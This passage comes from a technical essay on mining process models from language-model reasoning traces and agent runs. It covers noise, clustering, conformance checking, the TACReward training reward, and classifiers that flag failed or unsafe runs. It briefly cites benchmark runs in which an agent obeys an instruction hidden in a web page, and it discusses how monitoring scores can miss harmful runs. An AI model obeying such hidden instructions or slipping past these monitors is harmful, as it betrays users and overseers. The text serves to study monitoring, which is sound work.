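Suppose a language model always writes RPCVA, but in 1% of traces the labeller swaps Compute and Verify, producing RPVCA. The chance of at least one such error is 63% in 100 traces and over 99.99% in 1,000. The unfiltered inductive miner returns the correct sequence from a clean log, but a single swapped trace makes it return Compute and Verify as parallel activities. The resulting process model has perfect fitness and, because both orders are in the log, perfect precision, so neither score can be used to detect the error.

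Weber, Bordbar and Tiňo, in *A Framework for the Analysis of Process Mining Algorithms*, give an exact formula for this effect in the alpha miner. Write π(*ab*) for the probability that a trace contains *a* immediately followed by *b*. The chance that the miner concludes after *n* traces that *a* leads to *b*, and never the reverse, is

(1 − π(*ba*))^*n* − (1 − π(*ab*) − π(*ba*))^*n*.

The first term is the chance that the reversed pair has not appeared. The second removes the cases in which neither order has appeared. Without errors, the result approaches 100% as the log grows. With our 1% error rate, it is 90% for 10 traces, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000.

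In clean simulations of two processes without loops, Weber and colleagues' formulas closely predicted how many traces were needed for a 95% chance of recovering the correct model. The predictions were 31 traces for the smaller process and 75 for the larger, and the actual numbers were 29 and 75. Weber and colleagues also point out that if two activities occasionally appear in reverse order, they may really be parallel, with one order much more common than the other. No miner can distinguish this from noise, because the log looks the same in both cases.

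Filtering helps if the cutoff is a share of the log. Dropping every variant that makes up less than 5% of the log almost always removes the swapped traces. Collecting more traces then helps again, because the observed share of errors settles near 1%. But the same cutoff would remove the 4% of traces in the example log that go straight from Read to Answer, which a safety auditor might care about most. The miners' own filters are less reliable here. The inductive miner's filter never runs on this log, and in a large log the false arrow from Plan to Verify can pass the heuristics miner's threshold.

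With reasoning text, the analyst can do better by reading the unusual traces. Ten out of 1,000 is a manageable number, and the text will usually show whether the language model really checked before calculating.

To test the effect of noise, Leemans and colleagues took 10,000 traces from an artificial process with 1,000 activities and added up to 100,000 noisy ones, each with one event inserted or removed. At the highest noise level, the directly-follows graph had 118,262 arrows, compared with 32,012 for the true process. The unfiltered inductive miner still reproduced everything the true process allowed but lost precision. The filtered version's precision fell to about 0.8, roughly the same as a flower model's. A version that filters only the directly-follows graph kept higher precision but lost a little of the true behaviour.

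Those noisy traces contained only one error each. A ThinkARM response of average length would have dozens of wrong labels. The results are not directly comparable, though, because ThinkARM has far fewer activities. Maldonado Hernández (2025) warns more generally that tests on simplified datasets do not show how incomplete and irregular data affect an algorithm.

Even without added noise, a more representative log doesn't guarantee a better model. Van der Werf, Polyvyanyy and colleagues (2020), in *All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, drew samples of 1% to 90% from various logs and ran the inductive miner on each sample. For ten artificial processes, precision improved as the samples became more representative, but recall, a strict form of fitness, did not reliably improve and clearly got worse for one process.

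On a real log of 150,370 traffic fines, more representative samples tended to give process models with lower recall. On a hospital log in which 845 of 1,049 traces were unique, recall had no relation to sample quality. Reasoning traces are rarely identical, so the hospital log resembles them more closely. If two research groups mine different process models from the same language model, the cause may therefore be the mining algorithm rather than the quality of either log.

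### When a graph mixes two strategies

Random errors are not the only source of paths that a language model doesn't take. Suppose it has two strategies for a problem. In 50 traces it plans, calculates and answers without a check (RPCA). In the other 50 it starts calculating immediately and then checks the result (RCVA). The pooled graph is this:

```
R -50-> P -50-> C -50-> V -50-> A

R -50-> C      C -50-> A
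```

No trace follows the full sequence in the top line, although it looks like the main procedure, with Plan and Verify sometimes skipped. Every trace includes Plan or Verify, but never both. If we convert the counts into probabilities, RPCVA and RCA each get 25%, though neither ever occurs. A version of the inductive miner that can make single activities optional would produce a process model that allows the same four sequences. Its fitness would be perfect and its precision about 0.83, so the problem would be hard to detect from the scores.

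The same thing happens if RPCA comes from easy problems and RCVA from hard ones. Building a separate model for each group of problems solves this. When the strategies occur on the same problem, no existing label separates them, but the analyst can try *trace clustering*, which means grouping traces by similarity and then mining each group separately. Similarity can be measured, for example, by the arrows traces share or by the number of edits needed to turn one into another. In this example, two clusters would give two straight lines, each describing one strategy exactly.

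A clustering algorithm will usually return as many groups of traces as the analyst asks for, whether or not they correspond to real strategies. Smaller groups also make the models' scores look better. If every variant has its own cluster, each model scores perfectly, but together the models only reproduce the log. Splitting the log also leaves fewer traces for each model. If 1,000 traces are split into five equal clusters, a branch that occurs in 1% of traces has an 87% chance of appearing in a given cluster, compared with over 99.99% in the full log.

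Cho and colleagues divided failed agent runs into two clusters, using measurements such as how often a run repeated earlier states. For SWE-agent, one cluster contained runs stuck in a loop of edits, and the other contained runs that mostly submitted a wrong answer. These look like two real kinds of failure, although run length alone would separate them fairly well, at an average of 99 steps against 29. For SWE-smith, another set of coding runs, one cluster contained all but one outlier of the 123 failures, but the separation score was high, at 0.76 out of a possible 1.

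Splitting traces by a known property can also mislead when the groups differ in size. Cho and colleagues built one automaton from SWE-agent's successful runs, with 16 transitions, and another from its failures, with 60. The overlap between them was 0.206, on a scale where 1 means identical. This means that 13 of the 16 transitions in the successful runs also occur in the failures, although Cho and colleagues conclude that the two structures are largely disjoint.

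The failures may also have more transitions partly because there are five times as many of them (1,666 against 334). A command that occurs in 0.1% of runs has an 81% chance of appearing in the larger group and a 28% chance in the smaller one, even if it has nothing to do with failure. A fairer comparison would repeatedly draw 334 failures at random and build an automaton from each draw.

### When the sampling conditions change

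A log that combines traces from different temperatures, prompts or model versions is also a mixture. Temperature can have a very large effect on rare branches. If a branch depends on one choice between two tokens and has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

*p*^(1/*T*) / (*p*^(1/*T*) + (1 − *p*)^(1/*T*)).

A branch taken in 1% of runs at a temperature of 1 falls to about 0.01% at a temperature of 0.5, where a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would take over 29,000 runs instead of 299. At a temperature of 2, it rises to 9%. A graph mined at a low temperature can therefore look much tidier than one mined at the temperature people use in practice. Sampling at a higher temperature reveals rare branches in fewer runs, but it gives the wrong frequencies for normal use.

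Prompts can change the graph's structure. In Fournier and colleagues' calculator team, stricter wording alone removed a whole set of tool calls from the graph. To be interpretable, a log should therefore record the full prompt, the sampling settings and the exact model version, along with the date if the model runs on a company's servers.

Comparing two versions of a model takes more traces than describing one. Suppose the old version checks its work in 71% of responses and the new version in 61%. An analyst would need about 350 responses from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 responses from each, the analyst could easily miss it.

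### Testing whether a mined model is reliable

None of the studies of reasoning text covered so far ran a full set of stability tests on a mined process model. The following five tests would detect most of the problems above.

1. **Score the model on held-out traces.** Mine about 80% of the log and measure fitness and precision on the rest. If the model is supposed to apply to new problems, all responses to a problem should go in the same part. Precision needs a baseline, because a flower model can score well on some measures. Leemans and colleagues rescale it so that a flower model gets 0 and a perfect model gets 1. On a log of mortgage applications, one model's precision of 0.67 became 0.09, because a flower model already scored 0.63. Fitness alone is a weak test. For SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues' automaton had perfect fitness even when they reduced the log to two labels. Difficult logs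 deserve particular care. Kloppenburg (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Process Mining Tools*, used this kind of cross-validation on nine software logs and found that two of the tools, one of them a directly-follows miner, did poorly when a log was incomplete and its traces were dissimilar.

2. **Shuffle the traces.** The model should reject most traces whose steps are in random order. The shuffle should leave fixed features alone, such as Read at the start and Answer at the end, or the test will be too easy. It is also worth mining a model from the shuffled log. If its scores are nearly as good as those of the original, the miner has found little real order.

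3. **Resample the log.** Draw traces from the log at random, with replacement, until the new log is as large as the old one. Then mine it, and repeat this a few hundred times. The share of the resulting models that contain an arrow shows how stable that arrow is. A variant that occurs once in the original log will be missing from about 37% of the new ones, so any structure that depends on it will come and go. Polyvyanyy, Moffat and García-Bañuelos (2021), in *Bootstrapping Generalization of Process Models Discovered From Event Data*, use resampling to estimate how well a model describes future traces, and show that under standard assumptions the estimate becomes more accurate as the log improves. Simple resampling can't reveal a branch that is absent from the original log. The comparison should also cover the arrows themselves. Cho and colleagues found the same number of states in all five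 of their random splits, but that number depends only on how many labels there are.

4. **Label the traces a second time.** Use a person or a different language model, then mine both logs and compare the results. Agreement between labels is not enough. If one labeller swaps Compute and Verify in 10 of 1,000 RPCVA traces, the two sets of labels agree on 99.6% of steps, but the unfiltered inductive miner returns a sequence for one and parallel branches for the other.

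5. **Vary the filter.** Mine the log at a range of thresholds and record where each arrow disappears. Since the heuristics miner's scores rise with the number of traces, logs of different sizes should first be cut to the same size.

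## Conformance checking: measuring how far a trace departs from a model

Once an analyst has a process model, conformance checking can measure how far each trace departs from it. The process model doesn't have to come from the same log as the traces.

For the example log, we can use a reference model in which the language model reads (R), plans (P), calculates (C) one or more times with an optional check (V) after each calculation, and then answers (A). Three variants, RPCVA, RPCA and RPCVCVA, fit the reference model exactly and make up 95 of the 100 traces. The other five traces, four RA and one RPVCA, do not fit it.

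### Token replay

Token replay runs a trace through a Petri net. If an activity needs a token that isn't there, the software adds one and counts it as missing. Tokens left over at the end count as remaining. Fitness is

fitness = ½(1 − missing/consumed) + ½(1 − remaining/produced).

In the trace RA, reading produces a token that permits planning. Answering needs a token that is available only after a calculation, so the software adds the missing token. The planning token is never used, so it remains at the end. The replay consumes three tokens and produces three, including those that start and finish the process. With one token missing and one remaining, the fitness is 0.67.

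This method often understates how far a trace departs from the model. If the reference required five steps between Read and Answer instead of two, RA would still have one missing and one remaining token and score 0.67.

*Skill Learning Using Process Mining for Large Language Model Plan Generation* (Redis, Fani Sani and colleagues, 2024) compares plans that GPT-4 wrote for tasks involving several tools with known correct process models. One model contained two chains of steps that could run in parallel, one with two steps and one with four. GPT-4 put the last two steps of the longer chain before everything else. Token replay gave this plan a score of 0.9, because it found only one missing and one remaining token. An alignment gave it 0.66.

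### Alignments

An alignment pairs a trace with the path through the process model that resembles it most. It consists of three kinds of move.

| Move | What it means | Usual cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching | The trace and the model take the same step. | 0 |
| Trace only | The trace contains a step that the model's path lacks. | 1 |
| Model only | The model's path contains a step that the trace lacks. | 1 |

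The best alignment is the one with the lowest total cost. For RA it looks like this:

```
trace:   R  -  -  A
model:   R  P  C  A
```

The cost is 2, for the missing plan and the missing calculation. To turn this into a score, we divide it by the cost of an alignment in which nothing matches. Such an alignment has one trace-only move for each of the trace's steps and one model-only move for each step on the model's shortest path, which here is RPCA. The worst-case cost for RA is therefore 2 + 4 = 6, and

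fitness = 1 − cost / worst-case cost = 1 − 2/6 = 0.67.

Token replay happened to give the same score. But if the reference required five steps between Read and Answer, the alignment would have 5 deviations out of a possible 9, and the fitness would fall to 0.44.

RPVCA costs 1 out of a possible 9, which gives a fitness of 0.89. There are two ways to achieve this cost:

```
trace:   R  P  V  C  A          trace:   R  P  -  V  C  A
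model:   R  P  -  C  A          model:   R  P  C  V  C  A
```

In the first alignment, the language model wrote a check that doesn't belong there. In the second, it left out the calculation it was checking. An analyst who sees only one alignment could easily take it as the only explanation, although both score equally well.

Costs don't have to be equal. If we set the cost of a missing calculation to 5 and leave the other costs at 1, the fitness of RA drops from 0.67 to 0.40. The new cost also breaks the tie for RPVCA in favour of the superfluous check, but only because of the number we chose.

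The other three variants have a cost of 0 and a fitness of 1. Van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook defines the fitness of a whole log as 1 minus the total cost of all traces divided by the sum of their worst-case costs. In the example log, that ratio is 9/903, so the log's fitness is 0.99. The four traces with no written work hardly affect this number.

The main drawback of alignments is that they can require a lot of computation. In the worst case, the number of states the software has to search grows exponentially with the size of the model or the length of the trace. Even so, *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) and *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (2026) both describe alignments as the state of the art.

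### Precision

A flower model would give every trace in the log a fitness of 1, so fitness needs to be balanced by a measure of precision. One common way to compute precision is to count, just before each event in the log, how many different activities the process model allows next and how many of those actually come next in traces with the same beginning. Precision is the sum of the second count over all events divided by the sum of the first. Traces that don't fit the model are left out.

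For the trace RPCVCVA, the reference model allows one activity at each of the first three steps, and each occurs in the log. After the first calculation it allows three (a check, another calculation or the answer), and two of them occur. After the first check it allows two, and both occur. After the second calculation it allows three, but only the second check occurs. After that check it allows another calculation or the answer, and only the answer occurs. In total, the reference model allows 13 activities along this trace, and 9 of them occur in the log.

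Over all 95 fitting traces, the totals are 810 and 655, so the precision is 0.81. It is below 1 partly because the reference allows an unchecked second calculation, which never occurs in the log. The stricter process tree from the section on miners allows either a single unchecked calculation or a series of checked ones. It has the same fitness, but it reduces the first total to 675 and so raises the precision to 0.97.

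### Where the reference comes from

Analysts have no ready-made correct model of how to solve an arithmetic problem, so they must obtain a reference model. The source of that model determines what a deviation means.

The reference model can come from **the majority of the language model's traces**. A deviation then means only that the trace is unusual. If most attempts at a hard problem fail in the same way, the successful ones count as deviations. The scores can also rank an unchecked trace above a checked one. With the most common variant, RPCVA, as the only permitted path, RPCA, which has no checks, scores 0.89, while RPCVCVA, which checks both of its calculations, scores 0.83.

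A majority reference also requires some filtering. Fasolino (2026), in *Process Mining of Patient Flow in an Emergency Department*, mined a process model from 1,754 hospital stays with the inductive miner and compared the same stays with it. The fitness was 1.0, the precision was 0.71, and none of the stays deviated, although they followed 884 variants. Fasolino concludes that the department has no prescribed pathway. This may well be true, but the fitness is not evidence for it, because the inductive miner without filtering guarantees perfect fitness on the log it learned from. An analyst who did the same with reasoning traces would find no deviations, however erratic the language model was.

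A stronger model can also supply the reference. A deviation then means that the weaker model worked differently from the stronger one, or at least wrote up its work differently. The difference may be a mistake, a shortcut or a valid alternative method.

With **a written specification**, a deviation means that a run broke a rule. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) checks agents' tool calls against rules such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation". Its compliance score is 1 minus the broken rules' share of the total rule weight. In one example, two runs of an agent give the same correct answer to a question about some code. The first run searches the code and reads the file, while the second calls no retrieval tools. The second run breaks all three rules in the specification, which a test of the answers alone would not detect.

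Reasoning text contains only what the language model wrote, so a specification for it covers only how the work is written up. The number of deviating traces also depends heavily on how strict the specification is. If we require a check after every calculation, that number rises from 5 to 30 in the example log, with no change in the language model.

A deviation can also come from an error in the reference model or the log. Van der Aalst and Carmona's handbook describes a general approach in which the analyst decides how far to trust each of them. In ordinary conformance checking, the analyst trusts both completely. An analyst who trusts the log less might repair the trace, and one who trusts the reference model less might extend it. For reasoning traces, neither deserves complete trust. RPVCA, for example, might result from a labelling error.

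### Conformance as a training reward

The most ambitious use of conformance checking on reasoning text is TACReward, by Lee, Park, Sim and Bae, who posted the first version in October 2025 as *Reasoning-Aware GRPO using Process Mining*. It applies conformance checking to reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes responses, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual score for mathematics depends mainly on whether the final answer is right, so it doesn't show which steps were good. TACReward adds a score for the order of the steps.

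The calculation works as follows:

1. A stronger model, the teacher, supplies a solution to the problem, and the student writes its own.
2. Another language model labels each line of both solutions, using TACReward's list of 20 activities.
3. The inductive miner builds a process model from the student's response alone.
4. The software aligns the teacher's trace with that process model and calculates fitness and precision.
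5. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × fitness × precision / (fitness + precision). It ranges from 0 to 1 and is added to the rewards for a correct answer and a correct format.

Unusually, the student supplies the process model and the teacher supplies the trace under test. Fitness therefore falls if the teacher took steps that the student's model doesn't allow, and precision falls if the model allows steps that the teacher didn't take.

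Lee and colleagues tested TACReward with four training algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for 240 steps each. They evaluated the trained models on seven sets of mathematics problems but excluded two from their published averages. The table also gives averages over all seven, calculated from the scores on each set.

| Algorithm | Five sets, without | Five sets, with | Seven sets, without | Seven sets, with |
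| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 22.3 | 20.8 | 23.5 | 23.8 |
| RLOO | 20.4 | 21.6 | 24.2 | 25.5 |
| GRPO | 19.9 | 22.5 | 24.3 | 27.0 |
| GSPO | 17.2 | 30.7 | 22.5 | 32.5 |

The main reported result is that TACReward raised the average with GSPO from 17.2 to 32.5, a gain of 89%, but 17.2 is the average over five problem sets, while 32.5 matches the average over all seven. When the same sets are compared, the gain is 79% for five sets and 45% for seven, still by far the largest of the four.

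Lee and colleagues attribute this to a good match between GSPO and the reward, since GSPO treats a whole response as one unit and TACReward gives one score per response. They attribute the loss with PPO to its greater sensitivity to noisy rewards. A simpler possibility is that both results largely reflect chance on one Korean university entrance exam with 30 questions. This exam accounts for more than half of the five-set gain with GSPO, which went from 5 correct answers to 16, and for the whole loss with PPO, which went from 11 to 7. Plain GSPO did unusually badly on the exam, where the other three algorithms got at least 9 right. The table of results gives no margins of error, and differences of a few questions could easily be due to chance.

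Lee and colleagues also trained two reasoning models with GSPO and TACReward for 3,000 steps. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on its baseline on all seven sets, from an average of 46.8 to 57.3, and matched or beat every competing model in the comparison. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average rose from 36.2 to 37.5, but it got worse on two of the sets. The comparison doesn't include a model trained for 3,000 steps with GSPO alone, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from TACReward and how much from GSPO and the training problems.

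Lee and colleagues also report that the reward separates correct from incorrect responses, and that using weaker teachers has only a small effect on the results. A sequence of labels contains no numbers, so incorrect responses must also tend to differ in their labels. They may ramble or backtrack more, as responses to harder problems also do. Lee and colleagues argue that a teacher doesn't have to be right, only more mature than the student. If a weaker teacher works nearly as well, the student is probably learning a general way of laying out a solution rather than the particular steps that solve each problem.

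When Lee and colleagues rewarded only fitness during training, responses became longer, since a response with many kinds of step can accommodate almost anything the teacher did. Rewarding only precision made responses shorter. Rewarding both gave the best accuracy, averaging 30.7 across five sets, compared with 24.3 for fitness alone and 26.7 for precision alone.

The appendix shows three problems that each of the three trained models solved. On all three, the model trained on precision alone scored higher on the harmonic mean than the model trained with the combined reward to maximise it (0.67 against 0.65, 0.68 against 0.52 and 0.61 against 0.46). Three examples prove little, but they don't suggest that higher accuracy came from closer conformance.

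### How much of this is edit distance?

An ordinary process model summarises many traces, so it can show that two steps are interchangeable or that one is optional. A model mined from a single response cannot show either. If no activity repeats, the inductive miner returns the response as a sequence, and aligning the teacher's trace with that model means comparing two sequences.

We can write this out. Let the student's trace have *s* steps and the teacher's *t*, and let *L* be the length of their longest common subsequence, the longest list of steps that appears in both in the same order, not necessarily side by side. The best alignment matches those *L* steps and pays for all the others, so it costs *s* + *t* − 2*L*. The worst case costs *s* + *t*. Therefore

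fitness = 1 − (*s* + *t* − 2*L*) / (*s* + *t*) = 2*L* / (*s* + *t*).

The cost is the smallest number of insertions and deletions that turns one sequence into the other. If the student writes RPCA and the teacher writes RPCVA, the cost is 1 and the fitness is 8/9, or 0.89. Precision adds little here because the model allows only one next step at each point. Precision can fall only where the teacher's step differs from the student's, and fitness already counts those differences.

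The process model starts to matter when activities repeat. Suppose the student writes RPCVCVA and the teacher writes RPCVA. The 2013 version of the inductive miner converts the student's trace into a model that allows Read, Plan, any mixture of Compute and Verify, then Answer. The teacher's trace fits this model perfectly, but the precision is only 5/11, or 0.45, so the reward is 0.63. If the miner recognised that Compute and Verify repeat as a pair, its model would require a Verify after each Compute, and the reward would be 0.91. A reward based on plain edit distance would be 0.83.

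Repetition is common in long solutions, so TACReward is not simply equivalent to edit distance. But in this example the difference between the two depends on how the miner handles a loop, and it can be in either direction. Lee and colleagues write in their appendix that a model mined from one trace encodes ordering constraints, optional branches and loops. It does, but the miner must infer them from a single example. The student wrote two rounds, and nothing in its response indicates whether one round or three would also have been acceptable.

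The appendix also argues against edit distance, saying that it measures only surface changes and can't distinguish a missing step from a harmless reordering. That argument applies to edit distance between raw texts, where two wordings of the same step look different, but not to edit distance between labelled sequences, which would benefit from the labels as much as process mining does. An experiment that kept the labels but replaced the mining and alignment with the formula above would show what process mining contributes. The published comparisons don't include this experiment.

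A version without the fixed list of labels averaged 25.7 across the five sets, compared with 30.7 for the full method and 17.2 for GSPO alone. So 8.5 of the 13.5 points gained over GSPO don't depend on the list.

*SPEAR* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. It rewards a student's trace using the same formula as above, 2*L* / (*s* + *t*), but without process mining or labels for kinds of step. For mathematics, a simple text search extracts the formulas and assignments such as "x = 5", and the reward compares the student's list with the teacher's. Across two student models, three training algorithms and four sets of questions, this raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 2.3 percentage points. With GRPO, the only algorithm both papers tested, the gains were 2.2 and 2.3 points for SPEAR and 2.5 for TACReward on its five sets. The comparison is rough because the models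 and problems differ, but it gives no sign that the mining step adds much.

A simpler method would have practical value because TACReward increases the time for a GSPO training step from 10.9 to 67.2 seconds. GSPO alone could run for nearly 1,500 steps in the time that 240 steps take with TACReward, so comparing them at equal steps favors TACReward.

Edit distance can also be combined with explicit rules. Elkoussy and Perez trained a small model to follow procedures for calling tools. Half of the reward was for compliance, a quarter for the right answer and a quarter for a short edit distance to a correct run. On patterns outside the training set, accuracy rose by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5. They always used the three parts together, so it isn't clear how much the edit distance contributed.

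### Resemblance to the teacher

Lee and colleagues found that TACReward rises steadily during training, and they interpret this as the student's reasoning process coming to conform to the teacher's. But the training directly rewards responses whose labels resemble the teacher's, so we would expect a rise if the training works at all. The rise shows that the student has learned to write in a more teacher-like form.

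The labels also leave out most of the content. If a student writes "0.15 × 80 = 14" and a teacher writes "0.15 × 80 = 12", both steps get the same label. A sentence that announces a check can be labeled as a check even if it could not have caught an error. *SPEAR*'s reward does compare formulas, but a perfect match would show only that the student wrote the same formulas as the teacher in the same order.

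Other designers limit the damage by giving resemblance less weight. *ARCHER* (2026), which trains small models to write reasoning that software can execute, rewards matching a reference trace and including a verification step where the reference has one. It makes this reward smaller than the outcome reward and gives it only if the answer is right or the tool use is already good. TACReward has no such condition, so a trace that reaches a wrong answer can earn the full structural reward if its structure matches the teacher's.

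Rewarding a student for traces that resemble the teacher's can even move it away from the teacher's procedure. Suppose a teacher's traces follow the example log, and the student can't predict from a problem which variant the teacher used. If the student matches the teacher's frequencies exactly, writing RPCVA half the time, RPCA a quarter of the time and so on, its average score by the edit-distance formula is 0.88. If it writes RPCVA every time, its average is 0.92. Training would therefore push a student that had learned the teacher's full distribution to drop the recalculations and the unexplained answers. This would probably make it a better student, but a log of its traces would no longer show how often the teacher recalculates.

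The score is even weaker evidence about the computation inside either model. If the teacher model's trace shows longhand addition, a student model could add by parallel paths, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, but write out the longhand method and still get a perfect conformance score.

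## Flagging failed and unusual runs

When there are too many traces to read, a process model can help select which ones to examine. An alignment score can rank traces by how far they depart from the process model, but this helps only if the traces that depart most are the ones the analyst is looking for.

### What an alarm is meant to find

An alarm may be meant to find rare runs, failed runs, runs that broke a rule or runs that did harm. These groups overlap less than one might expect. In the example log, the single RPVCA trace is rare, but its answer may well be right. The four RA traces break any rule that requires written work, but their answers may be right too. Any of the 50 RPCVA traces could contain a wrong multiplication that its check missed.

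A harmful run can also follow the usual sequence of steps. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clinic agent that matches symptoms to departments. The agent may send a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department while calling its tools in exactly the usual order.

A run's departure from the usual path directly measures only how unusual the run is. To use it to flag bad runs, an analyst has to show that unusual runs in that log tend to be bad. In the SWE-agent log, 83% of runs fail, so failure is the normal outcome. Most runs also take a path that no other run takes, so a system that flags unfamiliar paths would flag most runs.

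Repetition is also an unreliable warning sign. Cho and colleagues found that failed SWE-agent runs contain about twice as many loops as successful ones, but on WebArena's web tasks successful runs loop more, averaging 9.9 loops against 6.4 for failed runs. Arigbabu (2026) points out more generally, in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, that an agent whose behaviour varies a lot may be exploring productively or failing to converge.

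### From fitness to surprise

Cho and colleagues tested whether their automata could predict which agent runs had failed. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random failed run above a random successful one. Fitness, which measures how well an automaton fits a run, had an AUROC of 0.5 to within rounding, the same as guessing. The automata fit nearly every new run perfectly, whether it failed or not.

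Surprise uses the counts that fitness ignores. If *C*(*q*, *a*) is the number of times that activity *a* followed state *q*, *N*(*q*) is the total number of steps out of *q*, and *k* is the number of activities, the estimated probability of the step is

*P*(*a* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*, *a*) + 1) / (*N*(*q*) + *k*).

The added 1 keeps the probability of an unseen step above zero. The surprise of a step is −log₂ *P*, measured in bits. A step with probability 1/2 has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/16 has a surprise of 4 bits. The basic score for a run is the average surprise of its steps.

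In the example log, Plan follows Read 96 times and Answer follows Read 4 times. The step from Read to Answer has a probability of 5/105, or 0.048, which gives it a surprise of 4.4 bits, compared with 0.1 bits for the step from Read to Plan. The average surprise over the whole trace is 2.2 bits for RA and 0.2 bits for RPCVA, although the directly-follows graph gives both a fitness of 1.

A rare run does not always get a high score. RPCVCA, with its unchecked second calculation, never occurs in the log but scores only 0.8 bits, because each of its steps is fairly common. Averaging can also hide one very odd step in a long run. In a run of 99 steps, a step with a surprise of 6 bits adds only about 0.06 bits to the average. Cho and colleagues therefore used four more measures: the highest surprise, the lowest transition probability, the share of highly surprising steps, and the change from the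 first half of the run to the second.

They also give a theoretical argument for using surprise, but it requires one model of successful runs and another of failed runs. If both kinds of run come from processes in which the next step depends only on the current state, the most powerful test for telling them apart compares a run's surprise under the two models. An analyst needs labelled examples of both kinds to build these models. A run that is surprising under a single model of all runs is unusual, but it has not necessarily failed.

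### Predicting failure on nine logs

Eight of the nine logs in the test have labels for success or failure. The ninth comes from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and contains 1,000 simulated agent runs labelled safe or unsafe. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of each log and tested it on the rest. They also cross-validated it by training and testing it on many splits of the training runs.

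The last column of the table gives the cross-validated score of a small neural network that used no automaton, only the count of each activity, the length of the run and a measure of how varied the activities were.

| Agent log | Held-out AUROC | Cross-validated AUROC | Without the automaton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tau2-bench telecom | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| WebArena | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| ATBench | 0.89 | 0.86 | – |
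| AgentNet (desktop tasks) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| tau2-bench airline | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| SWE-agent | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| tau2-bench retail | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 0.77 | 0.78 | – |
| SWE-smith | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

These scores are good for a method that takes so little computation. The classifier combined the five surprise measures with details of each state, such as message length and error rate, and learned from the labels which of these went with failure. On SWE-agent, the surprise of the transitions alone scored 0.452, slightly worse than guessing, while a comparison of success and failure models scored 0.626. On SWE-smith, surprise alone scored 0.719.

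The automaton also adds less than the headline figures suggest. Simple counts did just as well on the telecom log, which has the highest score. When Cho and colleagues switched the same neural network's input to features from the automaton, its score rose on all seven logs they tried, but only by 0.007 to 0.053.

In a simpler classifier for SWE-agent, the strongest sign of success was ending the run by submitting a solution. Long editing messages and editing errors were signs of failure. These signs would seem plausible to a software engineer, but they have little to do with the order of steps. Even submission is weak evidence of success, because just over half of the failures belong to a cluster in which 98.7% of runs submitted something. This implies that at least 73% of the runs that submit a solution fail.

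The ATBench result comes closest to a test for harm. Li and colleagues built safe and unsafe runs from the same scenarios. In the unsafe version, the agent gives in to a risk, such as an instruction hidden in a web page. In the safe version, the risk is absent or the agent handles it properly. A small classifier's AUROC of 0.89 is surprisingly high, given that GPT-5.4 labelled 73.7% of the runs correctly with the full text of each.

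The two figures are not directly comparable, partly because the classifier had trained on other ATBench runs. A pipeline of language models wrote all of these runs, and a trained classifier could learn patterns specific to that pipeline, such as longer tool replies where the pipeline had inserted an attack. The result would be more convincing if the classifier also worked on real incidents.

### Unusual traces and hard problems

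A classifier can also predict failure by recognising a hard task. Suppose a language model answers an easy problem and a hard problem 100 times each. On the easy one it always writes RPCVA and gets 90 answers right. On the hard one it always writes RPCVCVA and gets 10 right. A classifier that flags any trace with a second calculation would have an AUROC of 0.90 over the 200 traces, although it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones on either problem.

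Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, a paper from September 2026, expresses this as a formula:

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems).

Each comparison pairs a failure with a success, and λ is the share of these pairs in which both traces come from the same problem. In the example above, λ is 0.18, the AUROC within problems is 0.5 and the AUROC between problems is 0.99. If a log has only one trace per problem, λ is zero, and even a high pooled AUROC can't show whether the score would distinguish a good attempt from a bad one at the same problem.

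Bulut measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts success, using 192,315 public responses by DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 problems. Bulut scored each response by the share of other responses to the same problem that were correct. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without using the response's own text. For 92% of the problems, the share was based on only one other response.

In another test, Bulut re-examined a published finding that a language model's internal state after four tokens predicts whether its answer will be right. Bulut rebuilt the predictor on a public dataset with 256 responses to each of 128 mathematics problems. Across problems, it scored 0.849, close to the published 0.84. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers, it scored 0.496 (95% confidence interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it did no better than chance at any of nine later points, up to the 512th token.

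One experiment used two small models and an analysis plan fixed in advance. The baseline used only the problem and the model's identity, and adding signals from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85. This evidence is weaker because there were only 33 test runs. The confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.05 to +0.17, so the experiment could have missed a useful signal.

Bulut found that failures were predictable within 3 of the 22 problems. In two of them, the failed responses were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the language model had answered without reasoning. A mined graph might well show this as an arrow from Read to Answer, so a process model could help catch such failures. But these three problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures.

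These experiments used internal states and token probabilities rather than sequences of activities, so they don't directly test a mined model, but the same problem could easily affect the agent results. Cho and colleagues split their logs at random rather than by task. In tau2-bench, four language models attempted the same tasks, so runs of one task can appear in both the training and the test data. The tools a run calls may be enough to identify the task.

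A classifier trained on one language model's runs also predicted another's failures fairly well, with a mean AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.88 when it was tested on runs from the same model. This could be because the same tasks are hard for both models or because the models fail in similar ways. Calculating the AUROC separately for each task would help distinguish these explanations. Sampling many traces from a single prompt avoids the problem because the task difficulty is then constant.

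### An early warning that nearly always goes off

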